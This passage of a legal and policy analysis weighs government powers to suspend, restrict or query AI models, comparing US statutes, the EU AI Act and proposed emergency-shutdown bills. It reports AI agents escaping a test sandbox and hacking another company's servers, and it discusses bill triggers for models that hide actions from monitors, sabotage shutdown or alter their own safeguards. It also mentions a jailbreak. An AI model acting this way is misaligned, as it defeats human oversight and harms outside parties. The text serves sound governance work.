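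The president's communications powers are more drastic. Under section 606 of title 47, part of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States may close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control, with compensation for the owner. For radio stations, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. A data centre running an AI model sends messages by wire, but it also generates them, so a court might decide that it is not a communications facility. The power is also too blunt for a dispute over one jailbreak, because the president would have to close or seize control of a building that served many other customers to switch off a single model.

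### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials had already pressured Anthropic through the government's buying power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the events in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

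The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government allocate materials and services and require companies to put defence orders first. Because this is a power to compel supply, an official could not use it to take a model offline. An official might try to use it to have a safeguard removed, but it is doubtful that the Act can force a developer to provide a different product from the one it sells. The Act also lets the government collect information. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 executive order that made developers report on large training runs and safety tests, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so an official should check that it is in force before citing it.

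Hegseth did not carry out the Defense Production Act threat. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was "directing EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then announced on X that Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. The law firm Goodwin reported that the Treasury, State and Health departments had confirmed they were complying, and advised contractors to follow their existing contracts until they received a written modification.

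Hegseth used two statutes, and the courts have so far reached opposite results on them. The first, section 3252 of title 10, applies to military purchasing. According to Goodwin, it requires a joint recommendation by senior officials based on a risk assessment, a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notice to Congress. The firm also thought that the statute barred judicial review. The California court reviewed the designation anyway, and on August 27 it ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The department conceded that it had made procedural errors and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge found that the department had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the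 government, and the Fifth by denying the company a hearing beforehand.

In the same ruling, the court treated Hegseth's directive, which was announced online, as a final agency action, meaning a decision that a court can review and set aside. An official who posts an order on social media may therefore have taken a legally effective step, with the duties that come with it. The court also held that Hegseth had no statutory power to impose a boycott on contractors' unrelated business.

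The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, covers supply-chain risks in federal purchasing. Anthropic challenged its designation under this statute in the federal appeals court in Washington, in a case tracked by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still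 pending in November.

Each court ruled on a different statute, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Hegseth's wider boycott is unlawful. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court has enlarged what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. Even on the broader reading, the designation covers what the government and its suppliers buy, and it did not stop the public from using Claude.

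### Requests with unstated power behind them

An official who lacks clear power to order something can request it instead. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the US government's request. In its June 26 announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were and called the limit a "short-term step" towards wider release.

The official framework for such requests is the voluntary review in Trump's executive order of June 2, which allows the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the tests. The Brennan Center also expects developers to consider the legal and financial backlash they might face if they release a model against officials' wishes, and the treatment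 of Anthropic gives them reason to. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the June 12 letter as the mandatory approval regime that the executive order had disclaimed.

When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied, according to S&P Global, that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After that, a developer can hardly assume that it can refuse a request without consequences. The tools he meant are the export powers whose reach is in doubt, so a company may yield to a threat that would not survive in court. If it does, no judge rules on how far the power reaches. The company could at least keep that question open by asking the official to name the law behind the request and stating in its reply that compliance is voluntary.

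### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act includes a power to take an AI model off the market. The Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, authority over developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may require the technical documents the Act obliges developers to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Office first consults a board of representatives from the member states.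 It can then demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts.

Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to products customers already have. For a hosted model, both mean closing access. Although this is called a request, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

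The procedure suits disputes that last weeks better than ones that last hours. Before using any of these articles, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments on systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Under Article 94, which borrows from product-safety law, the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can shorten or skip that period, so it could order a model withdrawn the same day, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible.

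The first test may concern containment. In October 2026 The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as early as that month. Some lawyers doubt that it can, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission can withdraw a model from sale but has no power over the same model while its developer is still testing it.

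### Matching the power to the demand

| Power | Suspension order | Output restriction | Data demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export control | Sound for weights; doubtful for use of a hosted model | Indirect, as a condition of lifting a licence requirement | Not by "is informed" letter |
| IEEPA | Possible against particular foreign users | Weak, because of the exception for informational materials | Records of the dealings it regulates |
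| Communications Act, section 606 | Whole facilities, in war or under threat of war | No | No |
| Defense Production Act | No; it compels supply | No; officials might use it to remove restrictions | Reports on models and tests |
| Supply-chain designation | Government purchasing and contractors' work on it | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Yes | Yes, as a way to reduce a risk | Documents, test results and access to the model |

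For a suspension, a US official has the strongest legal basis for an order that stops the transfer of weights abroad or names particular foreign users with links to military intelligence. The more of the model's other users an order covers, the more it depends on an untested reading of "release". The Commission has a clearer power, but its procedure is slower.

Existing American powers are least suited to restricting a model's outputs. In June, Commerce obtained such a restriction by bargaining. It blocked access to the whole model, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to get access restored. California's attorney general instead relied on laws against the harmful content itself when dealing with Grok. An authority concerned with one kind of output will usually do better with such a law, because it can specify the output it wants stopped without restricting the rest of the model.

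Police ordinarily obtain a user's conversations under criminal procedure and wiretap law, which have their own rules for emergencies, and not under any of the powers in the table. The recipient should be suspicious of a request for someone's chat history that cites export control or the AI Act, whoever appears to have signed it.

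## Who should hold a dedicated emergency power

After the June order, members of Congress from both parties proposed emergency powers specific to AI. On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House. The same month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a longer House bill on the testing and oversight of advanced models. Anthropic also drafted a bill, which Politico published on October 16. Amodei then set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

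None of these is law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal AI legislation as largely stalled, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Anthropic had shown its draft to a few congressional offices and said in October that it would rewrite part of it. Amodei's principles are not yet bill text, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

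Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a rival bill, and called it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it concerns catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". If the bill is that narrow, it would not cover the June jailbreak or a model that hacks into other companies.

### The decision-maker in each proposal

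The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, but neither can veto the decision.

The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and does not need their agreement.

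Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

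### What would trigger an order

The Homeland Security Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
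- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Developers do this constantly, and without the exclusion a company could face a shutdown order because it caught its model hiding something in a test.

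The FRONTIER Act addresses future harm by requiring the Commerce Secretary to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by working on, storing, using or releasing a model, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

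The two bills would therefore allow action at different times. If a model were about to help someone release a pathogen, the Commerce Secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act before anyone fell ill, while the Homeland Security Secretary would ordinarily have to wait for deaths. If a model unexpectedly caused twelve deaths in a hospital, the Homeland Security Secretary could act at once, but the Commerce Secretary would have to show that a much larger disaster was possible.

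Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people and $1 billion, but lists fewer causes. The harm must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and the risk must be foreseeable and imminent.

### Measures and penalties

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year | Any developer of a covered model, whatever its revenue |
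| Models covered | Systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations |
| What an order can do | Stop the model running, end user access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use, in whole or in part |
| Maximum fine for breaking an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
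| Criminal penalty | None in the bill | Up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations |

Lieu and Moran would also make companies prepare for an order. Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring them to maintain the technical ability to carry out every measure in the table's first column, and companies that did not comply would face fines of up to $2 million a day. The rule could include intermediate steps, such as slowing a model's responses or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital that depends on a model, for example, may be safer with last year's version than with none. Homeland Security would have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

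Obernolte and Trahan would let the government's orders cover more models. An order could apply to a model the company uses only internally. It could also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by retraining the model under a new name.

### Test case: the OpenAI breakout of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that announced serious containment failures of their own within weeks. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, identifies the OpenAI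 model as GPT-5.6 Sol and presents the bill as a response to both this breakout and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models.

It is doubtful that the bill would have applied to the breakout. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking part in structured testing, which the bill excludes. Homeland Security would reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. Homeland Security has the stronger argument, because the exclusion is meant to protect developers who study dangerous behaviour, not to excuse a break-in at another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which would give OpenAI a reason to litigate.

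The revenue test is also ambiguous. A company is covered if it earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. The sponsors presumably meant the company's large AI systems in general, in which case OpenAI would easily qualify. But the phrase could also mean the particular system, and then no newly released model would qualify, because it earned nothing the year before. Homeland Security could clarify this by rule, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

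OpenAI might also dispute whether the trigger was met. If the agents broke into Hugging Face to complete a task OpenAI had set, arguably only their method was unintended, not their goal. The bill's examples, such as a system changing its own restrictions, suggest that the sponsors wanted to cover this, but the definition would be clearer if it referred to unauthorised actions as well as unintended goals.

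The FRONTIER Act fits the breakout better. It has no exclusion for tests, it covers models still in development, and its list includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control. The Commerce Secretary could have issued a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before making the full written finding that a longer suspension requires. The dispute would be over whether the Secretary had grounds to think that an incident causing at least $1 billion in harm was impending. The harm to Hugging Face itself did not have to be that large. If OpenAI had already contained the agents and closed the gap, there might be no such grounds.

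Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have taken the same question to a judge, who would not have had to defer to the department's view. Hashim says the draft handles containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act does. Amodei's principles include a government power to block risky training, which suits a case like this one because the danger arose inside a developer's own systems and did not depend on selling the model.

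### Test case: the June 2026 jailbreak

The AI Kill Switch Act would almost certainly not have applied to Fable 5. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused deaths, and Amazon's researchers appear to have been testing it. One of the bill's examples of lost control is a system behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a high-stakes context, and an official determined to act could argue that a jailbroken model does this. But the example illustrates a system pursuing an unintended goal, and Fable 5 was pursuing its user's goal.

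The bill also would not have prevented Lutnick's letter. It gives Homeland Security a new power without removing any from Commerce, so officials who found the bill's trigger too narrow could still turn to export law. Lieu's office said in its announcement that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June, but Commerce would still have had to do so under this bill.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would again have made the decision. The bill's list of dangers includes cyber weapons, and according to LawAI, Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities led her to support the discussion draft that preceded the bill. Lutnick's June letter gave no facts, but the act would have required him to explain in writing how the jailbreak could contribute to a billion-dollar incident.

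Anthropic had shown that weaker AI models found the same software flaws, but the bill's definitions would have undercut this, its main defence. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model, so the weaker models do not count as a source. Anthropic's other point, that the flaws were already known, would have been more useful. It could also argue that help anybody can get from a rival's model is "publicly available" under the first part of the definition. The two phrases support different conclusions, and Congress should choose between them, because every dispute over a jailbreak will raise the same issue.

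Even so, a Commerce Secretary acting in bad faith could probably have used the bill to reproduce most of the June suspension. A provisional order can last 45 days, longer than the nineteen days Fable 5 was offline, and during that time courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The bill entitles the developer to notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent, but it sets no minimum period. Officials might have claimed that the 90 minutes they gave Anthropic by phone were enough.

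The bill's strongest protection is a clause that makes the bill the only means of restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause binds "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States, including the President". It covers any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, which arguably includes a demand made by phone, and lets the developer sue. However, it applies only when the government acts because of such a risk. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, and he could have repeated it to stay within export law. Anthropic would then have had to prove that the jailbreak was a substantial part of the real reason.

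Anthropic's draft would probably have kept Fable 5 online, because Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that an incident on the required scale was imminent, despite evidence that other models could do the same work. It is less clear whether the draft would also have stopped Lutnick from using export law. Stanciuc reports that it bars every other agency from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the court procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls", in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If Cimino is right, Commerce could still send a letter under export law without going to court, and would usually do that rather than argue its case before a judge who owed it no deference.

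### Weighing the candidates

A single minister is the fastest choice. In June, about nine hours passed between the phoned demand and the complete shutdown. But Lutnick was acting on the president's instructions against Anthropic, which was already suing another department. No public evidence shows that the June order was retaliation, but in August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. A company in that position has reason to distrust an order from a colleague of the officials it is suing, even if the danger is real.

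Consulting several officials would improve the information behind a decision. CISA knows which hospitals and power companies might depend on a model, Commerce has people who test models, and the intelligence agencies may know whether a foreign government is using the jailbreak. A conference call among them would take an hour or two. Consultation would do less to prevent political abuse, because the officials named in the Kill Switch Act all serve the same president. Requiring each of them to sign a written statement would be better, since an official who doubts the evidence might only object privately when consulted but may refuse to sign. Several signed statements would also give a court more to examine later.

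A technical agency has the best claim to expertise. Commerce's own testers reportedly found nothing significant in Fable 5 before the order, and government testers later rejected Anthropic's first repairs as insufficient. The testers disagreed first with their political superiors and then with the company, as one would hope experts would. But an agency with sole power to issue orders might want days of testing before it acted, and its head would have to make decisions affecting hospitals, allies and trade that testing cannot settle. The agency also has to be able to disagree safely, and an Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints and may overrule would have little independence.

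Judges are the most independent of the four and the least expert. They can act quickly. Cimino compared Anthropic's procedure to US law on urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz points out that this law lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order, a short-term court order, without first notifying the employer. The standard of proof would make Anthropic's version slower, because a judge cannot responsibly decide every technical question afresh and weigh the harm to users in an afternoon. If the judge hears only from the government, much of the benefit of independence is also lost.

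How quickly the government decides may matter less than how quickly it is warned. The FRONTIER Act gives licensed outside evaluators up to 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary, and Anthropic's draft gives evaluators the same time to report one. Leaving out a judge to save three hours achieves little if the evaluator has already taken three days to report the danger.

These strengths can be combined. A minister could issue the order only if the head of a technical agency signs a statement of the danger, and the order could lapse within days unless a judge confirms it. Suspending a hosted model is reversible, so it makes sense to act before the judge has ruled. The first period should be short because the harm to users grows daily. People on opposite sides of the October dispute have accepted something close to this. Mowshowitz wants models taken down first, with a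 quick court challenge afterwards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, lists among its options provisional measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. Anthropic's leaked draft protects developers more than that option does.

Under the arrangement, officials could still extract concessions by threatening an order, because the case never reaches the judge if the company gives in. Only a rule against informal demands, like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, addresses such threats, and a company still has to be willing to sue to enforce it.

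### Objections to creating the power

Some critics do not want the government to have this power. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, described the June letter as a mandatory approval regime. A permanent statute could make that problem worse, because developers who know that a minister can halt a release will seek approval beforehand, and officials will come to expect it. This objection is not decisive, because the government can act without a new statute, as Lutnick did in June through export law. Mowshowitz argues that the government already has the power in practice, in "a terrible ad hoc fashion", and that a formal procedure would be an improvement. His argument holds only if the new procedure replaces the ad hoc one. On this point, that is a reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act, despite the gap in its exclusivity clause, to the Kill Switch Act.

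Another charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had used the phrase about Amodei's November plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related argument from a different political direction. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

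Regulatory capture can work by burdening smaller rivals or by weakening the regulator. Little in the emergency powers suggests the first kind. The Kill Switch Act applies only to companies with at least $500 million in relevant revenue, so its burden falls on the leading companies rather than newcomers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue threshold, but few small companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

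The second charge is better supported, at least against Anthropic's draft. Developers could pay the evaluators who check them, and the evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Anthropic can answer that it had just lost its best product to an unexplained order, and that any company in its place would want a court involved. Cimino said that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse" but that the bar must not be so high that nobody can use the power. Both concerns are reasonable, but the draft does much more to prevent abuse than to keep the power usable.

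The origin of a proposal is a poor guide to its merits. Amodei wants the government to impose rules that his own company would have to obey. It is more useful to ask whether a clause would make sense to someone who did not know which company had written it. A requirement for a judge's approval would pass that test, but an instruction to weigh only the harm done by blocking a model would not.

### How the bills deal with false orders

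Neither House bill specifies how a developer can tell that an emergency order is genuine. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect "upon service", the formal delivery of a legal document, but the emergency section does not say who may deliver it, through what channel or with what proof of origin. The bill requires a secure method for evaluators to send their reports to the Commerce Department, but has no similar requirement for emergency orders, which can shut down a model.

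The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address forged orders. The developer must confirm to the Homeland Security Secretary that it has carried out an order, so the department would discover a forgery when it received confirmation of an order it had never sent, though the model would already be offline.

The penalties discourage developers from checking who sent an order, though perhaps less than they seem to. Homeland Security can impose its $20 million daily fine only after notice and a hearing, and must consider whether the company acted in good faith. The FRONTIER Act reserves prison for wilful violations. A developer that spent an hour phoning the department would probably not be punished under either bill, but an engineer reading the letter at night may not know that. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a developer does not violate an order while it checks the sender, within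 a short, fixed period.

Court orders are easier to verify than ministers' orders. A federal court keeps a public list of its cases and has a clerk's office, so a developer could confirm a judge's order with someone other than the person who sent it. This is harder when the order is sealed or issued late at night. There is no equivalent way to confirm a minister's order unless the law creates one.

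## Writing an order that is no wider than the danger

Since June 2022, authorities in the European Union have used a standard form to order hosting providers, companies that store and publish what their users upload, to take down terrorist material within an hour. Regulation 2021/784 sets out the form, the deadline and the providers' rights. American law has no equivalent for AI developers. The European form was written for single posts and videos, but most of its contents would suit an order about an AI model.

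### The European removal order

The official who fills in the form gives the authority's name, their own name and post, a telephone number, the date and time, the legal basis and the exact web address of the material. The official explains why the material is terrorist content by ticking one or more of five categories, such as incitement or instructions for making explosives, and adding details. The form also shows where and by when the provider can challenge the order.

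An authority that has never sent a provider an order must explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours before sending its first, except in an emergency. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so a government could send all of them its form and contact details now, before it needs them.

The hour starts when the provider receives the order, unless the order contains obvious errors or too little information to carry out. In that case the provider asks for clarification, and the hour starts when it gets an answer. The hour also does not run while technical reasons outside the provider's control make compliance impossible. Under a rule like this, Anthropic could have replied on the evening of June 12 that it had no way to identify foreign nationals, and Lutnick would have had to choose another way of sorting users or openly order a full shutdown. A developer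 could abuse this right to gain time, so the regulation accepts only "objectively justifiable" reasons. An AI version should also require the developer to carry out whatever part of the order it can while it waits.

Authorities can send these orders across borders. A French authority that orders an Irish provider to remove a video must copy the order to its Irish counterpart, which may examine it within 72 hours. If the provider or the user who posted the video asks for an examination within 48 hours of learning of the order, the Irish authority must carry one out within 72 hours. An order that seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights loses its effect, and the provider must restore the video immediately. Providers therefore have to remove material reversibly and keep it for six months.

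### How the form has worked

Providers nearly always comply with orders to remove terrorist content. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports, from a European Commission evaluation, that member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026. As of April 2025, providers had taken the content down in 92% of cases. Providers carried out 243 of the 245 orders that Germany's federal police issued in 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report as per Article 8 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026). The Dutch authority issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, and WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026) found that providers met the deadline in almost every case, though smaller ones may struggle to.

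There is less evidence that the orders were correct. Heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) also reports that the German police received objections to six of their 2025 orders and withdrew all six. That is about 2% of the year's orders, and nobody knows how many other mistakes went uncontested. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 experts and searched every member state for court challenges. It found none by the end of 2024, and the officials it interviewed knew of no order that another country's authority had struck down. One official responsible for checking foreign orders admitted that they didn't always open the file because they trusted their European colleagues. Smaller providers tend to defer to the authorities' expertise. The right to object protects users very little if officials and providers each rely on the other to check the orders.

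Using a form also doesn't guarantee that an order will give good reasons. Some providers and outside experts told FRA that the explanations in orders were frequently inadequate. Orders had also sometimes omitted details of how to appeal, until Europol, the EU's police agency, built them into the template in its online system for sending orders. An AI authority could easily do the same, but it would still have to make the findings of fact itself.

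The Dutch authority drops about three-quarters of the material it flags because it doesn't meet the legal definition or disappears before an order can be sent. WODC found that the main delays come before the order, while officials make the legal assessment and check with the police that a removal won't harm an investigation. If an authority has spent a day preparing an order, it can usually give the recipient ten minutes to phone back.

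Most removals happen without any order. In the period when member states issued 3,400 orders, they also sent almost 190,000 referrals, which ask a provider to remove material voluntarily. Providers complied with 93% of the nearly 30,000 referrals that the German federal police sent in 2025. Referrals carry none of the regulation's safeguards, and some experts told FRA that providers may comply without properly reviewing the material because they fear that an order will follow. A country that sets strict requirements for orders to AI developers can expect its officials to favour informal requests, which avoid those requirements and which developers may comply with anyway. The rules should therefore require officials to give reasons for a request and state that it is voluntary.

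### Orders and crises under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers illegal content of every kind. Article 9, which Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 4 — 10)* reproduces, sets the minimum contents of orders that authorities issue under other laws, but does not empower anyone to issue them. Its list closely resembles the one for terrorist content. The article also limits an order's territorial scope to what is "strictly necessary" and requires the provider to tell the affected user about the order, the reasons for it and how to contest it.

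The platform X applies a similar territorial limit to terrorist content. According to its *TERREG Report 2025*, X withholds such material only within the EU, and within one hour of a "valid and properly scoped legal request". It removed three accounts and 12 posts this way in 2025. Developers of hosted AI models can also block access by country. Users can disguise their location, but an order confined to one country leaves the model available to everyone else.

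Article 36 applies in crises, which the Act defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* gives the opening of the article. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require the largest platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, take measures of their own choosing against it and report back. The Commission has to publish its decision. The decision can last no more than three months, with one possible extension of up to three more, whereas Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

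Negotiators added Article 36 to the Digital Services Act (DSA) in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* describes the addition as hasty and controversial among civil society groups. Article 36 may soon apply to an AI service. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, in its notice *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The extra duties that come with designation begin four months after a company is notified, so around the end of the year. It is less clear whether a crisis decision could cover answers that ChatGPT generates without searching the web.

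### India's rules on rank and speed

India has an ordinary and an emergency route for blocking online material. Section 69A of its Information Technology Act lets the central government block content on listed grounds, such as national security and public order. Under rules from 2009, a designated senior civil servant, of joint secretary rank or above, puts each request to a committee of government officials, and the platform or author ordinarily gets a chance to reply. In an emergency, the ministry's top civil servant can order the block first, but the designated officer must bring it to the committee within 48 hours. This resembles after-the-fact validation, except that the committee is not independent. The rules also keep requests and the action taken on them confidential, which makes it hard for an author to contest a block.

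The other route is section 79, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform can lose this protection if it leaves unlawful material up after the government notifies it. Since October 2024 the home ministry has run a portal, Sahyog, through which central and state agencies send these notices. X called it a censorship portal and went to court, arguing that it let officials avoid section 69A's listed grounds, committee and hearing. The Karnataka High Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, and X appealed.

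The government then tightened the rules on who may send a notice. Since November 2025 the sender has had to rank at least as a joint secretary, a director if the agency has no joint secretary, or, in the police, a specially authorised deputy inspector general. The notice must give the legal basis, the unlawful act and the exact web address, and a more senior official reviews the notices every month. In February 2026 the government cut the time to comply from 36 hours to three. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that such short deadlines leave no time for a person to assess a notice and push platforms towards automatic removal.

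Requiring a senior signature limits how many people can issue an order casually, and it gives the recipient something to check. But it does little to improve the evidence behind the order. Lutnick was a cabinet member, yet his letter contained no facts.

### What an order to an AI developer should contain

| The order should state | What goes wrong if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| The legal provision, and whether the letter is an order or a request | The developer may treat a request as binding, and a court cannot tell which power to examine |
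| The facts: what happened, how officials know, and what harm they expect | The developer may repair the wrong fault, or be unable to show that it has repaired the right one |
| The exact model and version, and the products and cloud platforms that carry it | The model stays reachable through a forgotten product, or a repaired version stays offline |
| Whom it affects, sorted by something the developer records | The developer has to shut out everybody |
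| The result required, in terms that engineers can test | Engineers guess, and block too much or too little |
| The deadline, as a clock time with its time zone | Staff work to different deadlines, especially if someone has also phoned |
| The expiry date, and what would end the order sooner | The restriction lasts until officials feel like lifting it |
| How and where to object, and how soon an answer is due | The developer complains to the press or to the officials who gave the order |
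| A named contact who is available at any hour | Nobody can catch a forgery or a plain mistake before the model goes down |

An order can identify a video by its web address, but a model is harder to identify. Developers change a model's filters without changing its name, and they sell the same weights under different names, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If an order names only "Fable 5", it is unclear whether it still applies after the developer adds a filter. An order that names only the weights would take Mythos 5 away from network defenders because of a fault in Fable 5's safeguards. It is better to name the product and cover any version of it that still answers a specified set of prompts. Because the prompts may be dangerous, the authority should send them separately from the order and not publish them.

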